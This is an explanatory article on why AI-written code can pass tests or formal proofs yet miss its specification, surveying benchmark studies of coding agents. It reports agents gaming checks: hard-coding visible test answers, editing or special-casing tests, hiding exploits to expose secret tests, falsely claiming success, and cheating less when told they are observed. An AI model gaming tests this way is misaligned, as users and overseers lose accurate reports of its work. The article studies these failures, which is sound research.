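# When machine-generated code passes its tests and proofs but not its specification

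## What a passing verdict says

Software developers use automatic checks to accept or reject most programs. A test runner executes a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof tool goes further and establishes by logic that the program meets a written description of its task. These checks matter more now that AI systems write much of the code. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes coding agents that produce code faster than people can review it, so a passing check often replaces human review. Yet a program can pass its tests, or come with a valid proof, and still do the wrong thing.

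### Intent, specification, program and checker

Intent is what the person who asked for a program wanted it to do, whether or not anyone wrote that down. A specification is a written statement of what the program must do, and it is formal if a machine can reason about it. The program is the code, and a checker is any other program that gives it a pass or fail verdict, such as a test runner, a program verifier or a proof assistant.

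Someone who asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers probably wants ascending order, with every number kept, including repeats, and probably expects the function to handle an empty list. The request states none of this, though most programmers would guess it. Guessing does not always work, as *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows with a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person expects 1, 2, 3, 4, and another expects 1, 3, 4 because they want any repeated number removed entirely. A language model typically writes code for the first reading.

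A formal specification settles such questions with a precondition, what it assumes about the input, and a postcondition, what it requires of the output. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, programmers write these after the keywords "requires" and "ensures" (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026, *AxDafny*). The sorting specification in *Loop invariants* (2012) has the precondition that the array contains at least one element. Its postcondition has two clauses, which require the output to be in ascending order and a rearrangement of the input, with each element occurring the same number of times.

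Verification checks whether the program meets the specification, and validation checks whether the specification is the right one. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes Barry Boehm's 1984 wording of the two questions, "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?" A machine can carry out the verification but cannot finish the validation, because that means comparing the specification with what somebody has in mind. *Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook series *Software Foundations*, quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis on this: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means."

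*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a program that passed its proofs but didn't work correctly. AI agents wrote an implementation of SSH, the protocol for logging in securely to a remote computer, together with its proofs. The verifier proved all 1,190 of the logical statements it needed, but the agent had swapped two of the fields that go into each session key. When the program was tested against OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the opening handshake appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet was wrong. The proof itself had no mistake. It covered run-time errors such as overflow and out-of-bounds access, and nobody had written the rule for deriving keys into the specification.

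### Tests and proofs

A test suite is a finite set of inputs with expected outputs. *Sort* contains a single test for its sorting function, which requires the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5 to come back as 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 9. A function that ignores its input and always returns the second list passes. Adding tests rules out more programs like that, but never all of them. There are 2³²⁰ possible lists of ten 32-bit integers, or about 10⁹⁶, and no suite covers more than a tiny fraction of them.

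Developers have two common ways to make it harder for an incorrect program to pass a small set of tests, whether by accident or by design. They can hold out some tests that the program's author, human or AI, never sees. They can also make mutants, which are copies of the program with one small deliberate change, and see whether the check rejects them. If someone reverses the comparison in a sorting function and every test still passes, the tests don't adequately check the order of the output.

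A proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition. It manages this in a finite number of steps by reasoning about the structure of the program instead of running it. The function in *Sort* is insertion sort: to sort a list, set the first number aside, sort the rest, and insert the first number where it belongs. The proof needs two facts about the insertion step:

- Inserting a number into an ascending list gives an ascending list.
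- The result contains the old elements plus the new one, and nothing else.

An empty list is already in order. If the function sorts every list of length n correctly, the two facts imply that it sorts every list of length n + 1 correctly. By induction, it sorts lists of any length, including ones too long for any computer to store.

An error in a postcondition affects the verdict on every input, whereas an error in one expected output affects only one test.

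### Two families of proof tool

Program verifiers such as Dafny, and Verus for the Rust language, check code that is written together with its specification. The verifier turns both into proof obligations, which are logical statements that an automatic solver must prove before the verifier accepts the program. If the code contains a loop, the programmer or the AI model usually has to supply an invariant, a condition that stays true on every pass. For a loop that sorts an array, the invariant could be that the first i elements are in ascending order and the whole array is still a rearrangement of the input. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, explains that the invariant must hold before the first pass, that each pass must preserve it, and that it must imply the postcondition when the loop exits. When i has reached the end of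 the array, the sorting invariant is the same as the postcondition: the whole array is in ascending order and is a rearrangement of the input.

Verus accepts a function when the solver z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every one of its queries. For each query, z3 looks for a counterexample, a set of values that would make an obligation false. "Unsatisfiable" means that no such values exist, so the obligation holds. Philipp points out that this answer is harder to check than a counterexample, whose values anyone can try out, because a bare "unsatisfiable" comes with nothing to inspect.

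Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) do produce a complete formal proof that can be inspected. The user states a theorem about the program and builds the proof, mostly with tactics, which are commands that search for or assemble pieces of the argument. A small part of the assistant called the kernel then checks every step. According to *Trust*, a guide to Lean's kernel, users don't need to trust the tactics, however complicated they are, because tactics have to produce a proof in the kernel's own language. Other people can also check the same proof with a separately written kernel.

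According to Tan, automatic solvers make proofs faster to write but limit what they can express, while proof assistants allow a wider range of reasoning but require more work. Some languages, such as F*, combine the two.

### The verdict as a formula

The verdict has the same logical form in both families. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, write P for the precondition, Q for the postcondition and M for the program, treated as a function from inputs to outputs. With G for the assumptions that the proof starts from, a pass means that the checker has derived

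G ⊢ ∀x ( P(x) → Q(x, M(x)) )

The formula means that, under the assumptions G, for every input x that satisfies the precondition P, the program's output on x satisfies the postcondition. If an input does not satisfy P, the formula is true for that input whatever the program does. A sorter that crashes on an empty array can therefore still meet the specification in *Loop invariants*, which assumes at least one element.

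The formula leaves four things to trust.

P and Q are the specification. The checker takes them as given.

G contains the axioms, statements that the checker accepts without proof. Some are harmless, such as the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. But a user can add others, and The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that false or mutually inconsistent axioms undermine every proof that uses them. An unproved assumption is either an axiom or a marker, such as "assume", "admit" or "sorry", that makes a checker accept a claim without proof.

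The symbol ⊢ stands for the derivation, and trusting it means trusting the checker. A soundness bug is one that lets a checker accept a false statement as proved. In a proof assistant, the kernel is the most important code for soundness. In a solver-based verifier, the most important code is the solver and the translation from program to queries, both of which Philipp describes as large and fast-changing.

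M is a logical model of the code, but a processor runs the machine code that a compiler produced. The SSH program and its companions were compiled with GNAT/GCC, which is not a verified compiler, and Philipp accepts that a compiler bug could invalidate a guarantee that holds for the source code.

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, divides the problem of trust in a similar way, asking two questions about a file that supposedly contains a formal proof. "Is it a theorem?" is a formal question, which a machine can check for anyone who trusts the machine. "What theorem is it?" is informal, and a person has to answer it by reading. Once a trusted checker has accepted the proof, that person only has to read the outstanding assumptions, the statement of the theorem and all the definitions that the statement depends on. In the formula, these are G, P and Q, plus the definition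 of M.

Software adds the step from M to the running machine. A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for its conclusion to be true of the running program. Careful projects publish theirs, as seL4, a formally verified operating-system core, does in *What the Proofs Assume*. One assumption listed there is that the hardware model captures every channel through which information could leak, which the developers know is false because the model leaves out timing. The compiler and linker are not on the list for the processor types on which the project has also verified the binary.

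### A wrong sorter that passes

Suppose the postcondition for sorting is only that the output is in ascending order. *Sort* formally defines a list as in order if it is empty, has one element, or has every neighbouring pair in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification on every input, so the checker is right to accept it.

Few programmers would hand in such a function. An AI model rewarded for each pass has more incentive to, because this is about the shortest program that passes. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Tan uses the narrower term specification hacking for when a program satisfies a flawed formal specification without doing the intended task.

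The second clause requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. A function that always returns an empty list fails this clause on every nonempty input, so the checker rejects it. The second clause would not be enough alone, since a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. *Specifications in Practice*, a set of course notes for Lean, mistakenly states that returning an empty list would satisfy the rearrangement clause. The formal definitions in the same file are correct and rule this out, but Lean does not check the English around them.

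With both clauses in place, only one output is possible for any list of numbers. *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) proves this by induction. Two ascending rearrangements of the same list must both begin with its smallest element; remove that element from each, and the same argument applies to what is left. The added clause has turned a weak specification, which allows two programs to give different outputs for the same valid input, into a strong one, which allows exactly one output for every valid input and has at least one valid input. (A vacuous specification is one whose precondition no input satisfies, so that every program meets it.)

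A specification can be strong but wrong, for example if it requires descending order when the user wants ascending order. A specification that is strong for one task may also not be strong for a similar one. When a program sorts records by a key, as in the exercise *specifications for a sorting program*, the specification allows two records with equal keys to come out in either order. This matters only if the user wanted ties to keep their original order.

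The two clauses also set no limit on running time. A sorter that tried every possible arrangement until it found an ascending one would satisfy them. Breen and colleagues encountered the same problem with competition problems they had translated into Dafny. Of 75 verified solutions to the easy problems, 43 exceeded the contest's time or memory limit when compiled to Python and run, and none gave a wrong answer. Dafny's translation into Python caused part of the slowness, but the specifications also included no speed requirement.

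Even if P and Q match the intent exactly, a wrong sorter can pass through any of the other three trusted parts:

- An assumption: someone adds the false axiom that any two lists are rearrangements of each other, and the function that returns an empty list passes again.
- A checker bug: the verifier asks its solver for an input that is not a rearrangement of the empty list, the solver wrongly returns "unsatisfiable", and the same function passes.
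- A compiler bug: the proof of insertion sort is sound, but the compiler turns "less than or equal" into "greater than or equal", and the machine code sorts in descending order.

Running any of these on the list 3, 1, 2 would expose the fault immediately, because a test executes the compiled program without using axioms or a solver. Running the SSH program with OpenSSH exposed its swapped key fields in much the same way. A fault that affected only lists of more than a million elements would get past the three-element test too.

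## How code passes tests without doing what was asked

If the tests are a random sample of inputs, the chance that they all miss a fault is easy to calculate. Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same source. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n tests miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

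A program that gives a wrong answer once in every thousand uses has about a 37% chance of passing a thousand random tests. The tester would need about 3,000 tests to bring that chance below 5%, and about 3 million if the program failed only once in a million uses.

The formula holds only if the tests resemble the inputs the program receives in use. Programmers usually choose tests by hand, and someone who forgot an unusual case when writing the code may forget it again when writing the tests. The formula also fails if someone has fitted the program to the tests. An author who can see the tests can store all thousand expected outputs in a table and have the program look them up. That program is certain to pass the tests, even though it fails on nearly every other input and p is therefore close to 1.

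Trial and error can have a similar effect even if nobody intends it. A program that fails on 0.5% of inputs has only a 0.7% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. If an agent writes 100 such programs with unrelated faults, the chance that at least one passes is about 49%. Coding agents work much like this, revising the code and rerunning the tests until everything passes. Training a model on test results applies the same selection to the model itself.

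Held-out tests bring the calculation back, as long as the agent gets no chance to revise its program after failing them.

### Visible tests and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses held-out tests to measure how much visible tests overstate a program's quality. Its 30 programming tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). For each task, the agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it can run any number of times. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features.

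One task is to build an SQL database, which stores tables and answers queries about them. Its visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, each separately. A held-out test can require all three in one query. The specification calls for such combinations, and the reference version passes both sets of tests, so a correct program should too. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

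Δ = s_visible − s_held-out

where each s is the share of tests passed.

About 2,000 experiments tested three coding agents: Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode running several other models. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent for improvements and selected which version to build on. Scores on the visible tests were close to 100% in most settings, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones with each of the outer program's three search methods.

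The gap was larger for larger programs. Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract that it grew by 28 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. In the main text, they give a figure of about 27 points and specify that it applies to the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor guide to the gap on any single task. The worst gap, however, was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

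Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of ways features can interact, which rises much faster than the number of features. Some of the growth may also come from large programs having far fewer visible tests per line. In the benchmark, tasks under 10,000 lines have an average of 53 visible tests and tasks over 25,000 lines have 54, although the larger programs are about nine times as long.

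The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the worst gaps often widened as it went on. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues append to the paper, agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The study compared the share of tasks on which the public speed score improved with the share on which real training runs became faster. The difference rose from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

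The most extreme program in the benchmark came from the task of writing a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced code that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program selected the table because it had access only to the visible scores.

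### How much of the gap is gaming

Zhao and colleagues define any positive gap as reward hacking, but an agent that honestly tries to build a database and fails to make the parts work together also produces one. One database passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this agent was not deliberately gaming the tests. After inspecting a range of the generated programs by hand, they concluded that deliberate exploits are rare and that failures to combine features are much more common.

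Two of their other results also point to a lack of skill. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps. They scored about the same as weaker models on the visible tests, so the whole difference came from the held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible set. This cut the gap on the SQL database from 35 points to 9, but raised it by 25 points on the C compiler and made little difference on several other tasks. If agents had neglected combinations only because no visible test covered them, the gap should have shrunk on most tasks, so some combinations were apparently just hard to get right.

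A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision shows how a gap between visible and held-out test results can arise without gaming. Its developers had never used this benchmark and had worked from a standard collection of over 900 C programs, all of which the compiler handled correctly. On the benchmark, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the failures came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The standard collection contains only valid programs, so nobody had noticed that the compiler accepted invalid ones. These held-out tests check a requirement that tests of working features do not cover, rather than combinations of features that the visible tests already cover.

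A small gap is not always a good sign. Some agents had a gap of zero on the compiler task because their programs did not work at all.

Reading the code may be a better way to tell whether an agent gamed its tests than running held-out tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code the answers or edit the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at spotting the clear cases, and held-out tests added very little. The SpecBench gap is good evidence that scores on visible tests overstate how well large programs work, but much weaker evidence of how often agents cheat.

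### Perfect scores without the requested library

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) describe a failure that more tests of the same kind would not have caught. They gave GitHub's Copilot agent a working data table written in React, a framework for building web pages, and asked it to rebuild the table in another framework, Angular, as a library that other programs could reuse. 222 browser tests checked that the new table behaved like the original. A library cannot appear in a browser by itself, so the tests ran on a small demo application that was meant to use the library.

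Claude Opus 4.7 was used for nine of the 18 runs and GPT-5.5 for the other nine. In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, it could run the tests and see by name which ones passed, but it could not read their code. Only six of these twelve runs had instructions that described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

Without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. With access, eleven of the twelve runs scored 221 or 222. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library scored 161. Ma and colleagues examined four parts of each program: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In five of the six GPT-5.5 runs with access, and two of the six Claude runs, the agent had put at least one of these parts directly into the demo, and the library's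 version was missing or unused. One GPT-5.5 run scored 221 with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, though the agent's final message described reusable table components.

To confirm that a library part was unused, Ma and colleagues replaced its code with code that does nothing and reran the tests. This is the same idea as mutation testing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In a Claude run where the demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail. None of the twelve library parts they had classed as present but unused made a difference to the tests.

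This fits the broader definition of reward hacking, but Ma and colleagues do not use the term because the tests were accurate and a proper library would have passed them all. The request for a reusable library was about where the code should be, which tests of what appears on the screen cannot check. The code would also have passed held-out tests of the same kind. The experiment covered one task and two models, with three runs per setting, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is. Ma and colleagues also leave open whether the agents knew they were falling short.

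### Tasks that no correct program can pass

A pass is easier to interpret if no correct program can pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. If a function should return 4 for the input 2, the "one-off" version of the task has a test that requires 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds another that requires 5. Zhong and colleagues told the agents to follow the written description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any test that was wrong. Any pass therefore breaks the instructions, and they count it as cheating.

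They made both versions of 103 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing real bugs in open-source Python projects. GPT-5, then a leading model, cheated on 76% of the one-off bug-fixing tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. The agents also had tools for editing files, including the tests, on the bug-fixing tasks, whereas they could only submit code on the contest problems. Most models cheated more often on the contest problems when they were given tools.

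Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test input and returned the output needed to pass, or that counted calls to a function and changed its answer on the second one. In one task, the tests required an error code to equal two different pieces of text. GPT-5 wrote a new type of object that counts as equal to any text, and both tests passed.

A pass on an impossible task always violates the instructions, but the agent may not have meant to cheat. Claude Opus 4.1 was asked to replace some outdated option names in Django, a web framework, but a wrong test required the old names to take priority. Claude followed the test and said it did so for backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. When they hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero. Most of the programs that still passed seemed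 to be written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests.

Hiding the tests also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them avoided most of that cost, but it didn't stop methods such as special-casing. Zhong and colleagues had more success with two changes to the instructions:

- On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any faulty test. OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33% under the strict prompt. The wording mattered less on the bug-fixing tasks, where GPT-5 went from 66% to 54%.
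- When agents could end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting bug-fixing tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

Giving the models more chances to submit raised their average pass rate on the original bug-fixing tasks from 80% to 83%, and their average cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

These models are now more than a year old. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) reran the contest problems with three current Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7%). All the cheating occurred on one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43%. In every case the final program contained a special case for the incorrect test. One special case cannot satisfy two tests that contradict each other, so no model passed a conflicting task.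 Sonnet's 43% is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 2.9% on the same kind of task, because Ghosh gave the agents tools and fewer submissions.

Haiku, the smallest of the three models, solved 57 of 60 tasks in their original form, so a lack of ability does not explain its low rate. In 16 of the 55 cases that Ghosh examined, the agent wrote the special case before running a single test, so the models did not cheat only after honest attempts had failed.

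Adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions made a large difference on the same 60 one-off tasks:

| Sentence added | Tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| "A person will review your work and the test results afterwards." | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

Sonnet solved 29 of 30 original tasks without any of these sentences, and 28 or 29 with each of them. The most effective sentence mentions no observer, so fear of being caught cannot be the whole explanation. Ghosh also gave Sonnet a second set of commands and told it, falsely, that nobody recorded them. Sonnet cheated on 4 of the 60 tasks and never used those commands to write the cheating code.

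Sonnet and Opus did not mention the special case while working in any of their 52 cases. When Ghosh asked for a final report afterwards, the models disclosed it in all 55 cases, including Haiku's. The request invited disclosure, because it asked for anything the user should know. Still, a person who saw only the passing tests would have had no warning, though they could have found out by asking one question.

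### Tests that reject correct code

The impossible tasks were artificial, but wrong tests also occur in ordinary benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard measure of how well AI models write software. Each of its 500 problems pairs a bug report or feature request with tests from the project that fixed it, and the model does not see the tests. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

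In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details of one solution. One task asked for a program that draws diagrams of Python code to show type information. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the request, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked things that nobody had asked for. One task describes a single fault in a function of SymPy, a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often repaired the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

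The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where faulty tests are more likely. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark. The audit examined failures, so it also doesn't show how many wrong solutions passed.

Tests like these can also distort comparisons between models. A model that cannot deduce an unstated requirement may still reproduce it from training data, because the benchmark's problems and solutions are public. Passing such a task is therefore better evidence of memorization than of programming skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including one that needed a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared around Django 4.1.

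OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents and researchers identified 200 broken tasks in one review, and software engineers identified 249 in a separate review. Some tests rejected correct programs, while others had such low coverage that incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review, so much of the disagreement between the two reviews was about tests that were too easy to pass.

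### How often current models cheat

The most recent comparison covers many more developers than Ghosh's experiment. Gray Swan, an AI security company, published it in December 2026 as part of a tracker, and it measures reward hacking by AI agents in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. At the other end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. TechRadar describes the scenarios as complex tasks, not specifically as programming, so the rates for code could differ.

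Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia, whose models were among the worst for reward hacking.

Even at the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, an agent would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities. Gray Swan makes the same point less precisely and says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero.

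Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero (2026) reviews the evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same, except among Claude models, and Zhao and colleagues found the opposite. The results probably conflict partly because the studies measured different things. A more capable model is better at making features work together, which reduces the gap that Zhao and colleagues' benchmark measures, but it may also be better at finding a way around an impossible test.

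More capable agents can also make it harder to keep held-out tests hidden. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. That month, Cursor used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful attempts.

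All of these figures come from tests of AI models, and some of the tests were designed to encourage cheating. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which the research organisation Transluce published in August 2026, covers 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. In around 2% of them, the agent severely misrepresented its success, for example by falsely claiming that a review agent had approved its code. That rate covers all the sessions, including many that may have given the agent no reason to cheat. It also measures false claims, so it may miss an agent that adds a special case without mentioning it, as Sonnet and Opus did in Ghosh's experiment.

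## What changes when tests are replaced by proofs

A proof covers every valid input, so a program that looks up stored answers no longer passes. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI should therefore prove its code correct instead of leaving people to review it. Nonsense in the model's proof matters little, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Until recently, proving code correct was too expensive for most projects. CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved it correct, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Kleppmann expected AI to make such work far cheaper.

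### The argument for proof-based benchmarks

*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, proposes that each benchmark task come with a formal specification. A model would have to submit both a program and a machine-checkable proof that the program meets the specification.

Part of their case comes from the history of coding benchmarks. When researchers added tests to HumanEval, an early collection of short programming problems, about a third of the previously passing solutions failed. Extra tests for SWE-bench later exposed 92 wrong patches. Each round of new tests catches real faults, but then someone finds a kind of fault that they miss.

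Amrollahi and colleagues accept that better tests help, but point out that no finite number of tests can establish correctness over a larger set of inputs. Their example is the binary search in Java's standard library, which found the middle of a range by adding the positions of its two ends and halving the sum. With more than about a billion elements, the sum can exceed the largest 32-bit integer and wrap round to a negative number. The fault went unnoticed for nearly a decade because nobody tested a large enough array. A proof would have had to show that the computed middle always lies between the two ends, which is false for such arrays.

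Tests also cannot establish that a program always finishes. A program still running after an hour might stop in the second hour or never. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide this for every program, but a proof only has to cover one program. It can show that some whole number gets smaller with every recursive call and cannot fall below zero. For insertion sort, that number is the length of the list still to be sorted.

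The drawback is that a correct program may be impossible to prove correct with the available tools and time. A missing proof is therefore not evidence of a fault, which affects how to interpret the experiment.

### Programs that nobody could prove right or wrong

Amrollahi and colleagues used two Lean benchmarks, Verina (189 tasks) and VeriBench (153 tasks). Each task is to write a single function, given a precondition, a postcondition and a set of tests. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote the functions. If a function passed the tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct. If every attempt failed, the model had up to 50 more to prove it wrong by finding a valid input for which the output violated the postcondition.

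| | Verina, Opus 4.6 | Verina, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 189 | 189 | 153 | 153 |
| Passed the tests | 142 | 136 | 60 | 44 |
| Then proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Then proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |

Of the 382 functions that passed their tests, the models proved a total of 66 correct and none wrong, leaving 316 undecided. Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of the undecided functions are probably correct. The experiment produced no confirmed case of a wrong program passing its tests. It measured how well two models, both since superseded, could write proofs under a tight limit of 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) per reply.

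Their six case studies are more direct evidence that tests miss faults. In each, a popular Python library contained a bug that its tests had accepted, and a short Lean specification distinguished the faulty code from the repaired version. One bug was in SymPy's function for generating derangements, which are rearrangements that leave no element in its original place. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the original, which matters only when the list is not already sorted. For the list 1, 0, the sorted copy is 0, 1, so the function accepted 1, 0 as a derangement even though neither element had moved.

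Amrollahi and colleagues wrote these specifications by hand after the bugs were known, and chose the six from about twenty attempts. Anyone who had thought of the property beforehand could also have tested an unsorted list. The derangement specification is also weak. It requires every accepted candidate to be a derangement but doesn't require the function to accept any, so a version that rejects everything would satisfy it. Amrollahi and colleagues made it weak deliberately, because they only wanted to distinguish one bug from its repair.

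### The doubt moves to the specification

The main objection to relying on proofs is that someone still has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this argument in *The proof is in the spec*, on the blog of Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification. They agree that AI-written proofs find real bugs. But to prove that a queue shared by several processes is correct, someone must first choose which property matters, such as memory safety or first-in, first-out order, and decide whether a request for memory can fail.

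The proof can also be about the wrong program. If an AI model translates code into Lean to reason about it, the proof applies only to the translation. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude produced essentially the textbook description of Etcd's method. This formal model passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's actual code.

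An experiment by Anthropic suggests that trying to prove code correct reveals more bugs when the rules to prove are supplied. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs, which break a rule that the software should follow. When Claude argued informally that the code was correct, without a proof checker, it found 8 of the bugs if it had to work out the rules itself and all 21 if the researchers supplied them. When it reviewed the code instead, it found 11 without the rules and 20 with them. Some of the bugs may have been in Claude's training data, but this applies equally to the results with and without the rules.

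Amrollahi and colleagues reply that a specification is easier to review than a set of tests. Reviewers can disagree about whether it matches the intent, but Lean fixes exactly what it means. They propose that human experts review each specification once, when the benchmark is built, so that it can be reused for every model tested later. An ordinary software project would benefit less, because its requirements keep changing and perhaps nobody else will reuse its specifications. One of the paper's authors, Clark Barrett, also has a commercial interest in the question. Metz identifies him in *Cyber Defence* as a co-founder of &Truth, a startup building AI to verify software.

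### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, reported a project that avoided much of this difficulty by choosing a property few people would dispute, that a program should not crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all of which belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source software.

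OSS-Fuzz relies on fuzz tests. The core of a fuzz test is a harness, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to a library, for example as an image to decode. Another program, the fuzzer, runs the harness on a huge number of semi-random strings and reports any that cause a crash. It usually makes new strings by changing ones that reached new parts of the code, so it tests more of the code than purely random strings would. A harness does not need a list of correct outputs, because a crash is a failure whatever the output should have been.

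The harness already contains most of what a theorem needs. Turning it into one takes four steps:

1. A compiler translates the harness and library into machine code for RISC-V, a type of processor.
2. Claude turns the fuzz test into a formal specification. Instead of a particular string chosen by the fuzzer, the specification refers to any string x that is shorter than 64 MB.
3. Claude writes a proof that the machine code meets the specification, using a mathematical model of the processor and of the Linux operating system.
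4. Rocq checks the proof.

The resulting theorem has the same form as the verdict formula for sorting:

∀x ( size(x) < 64 MB → safe(run(x)) )

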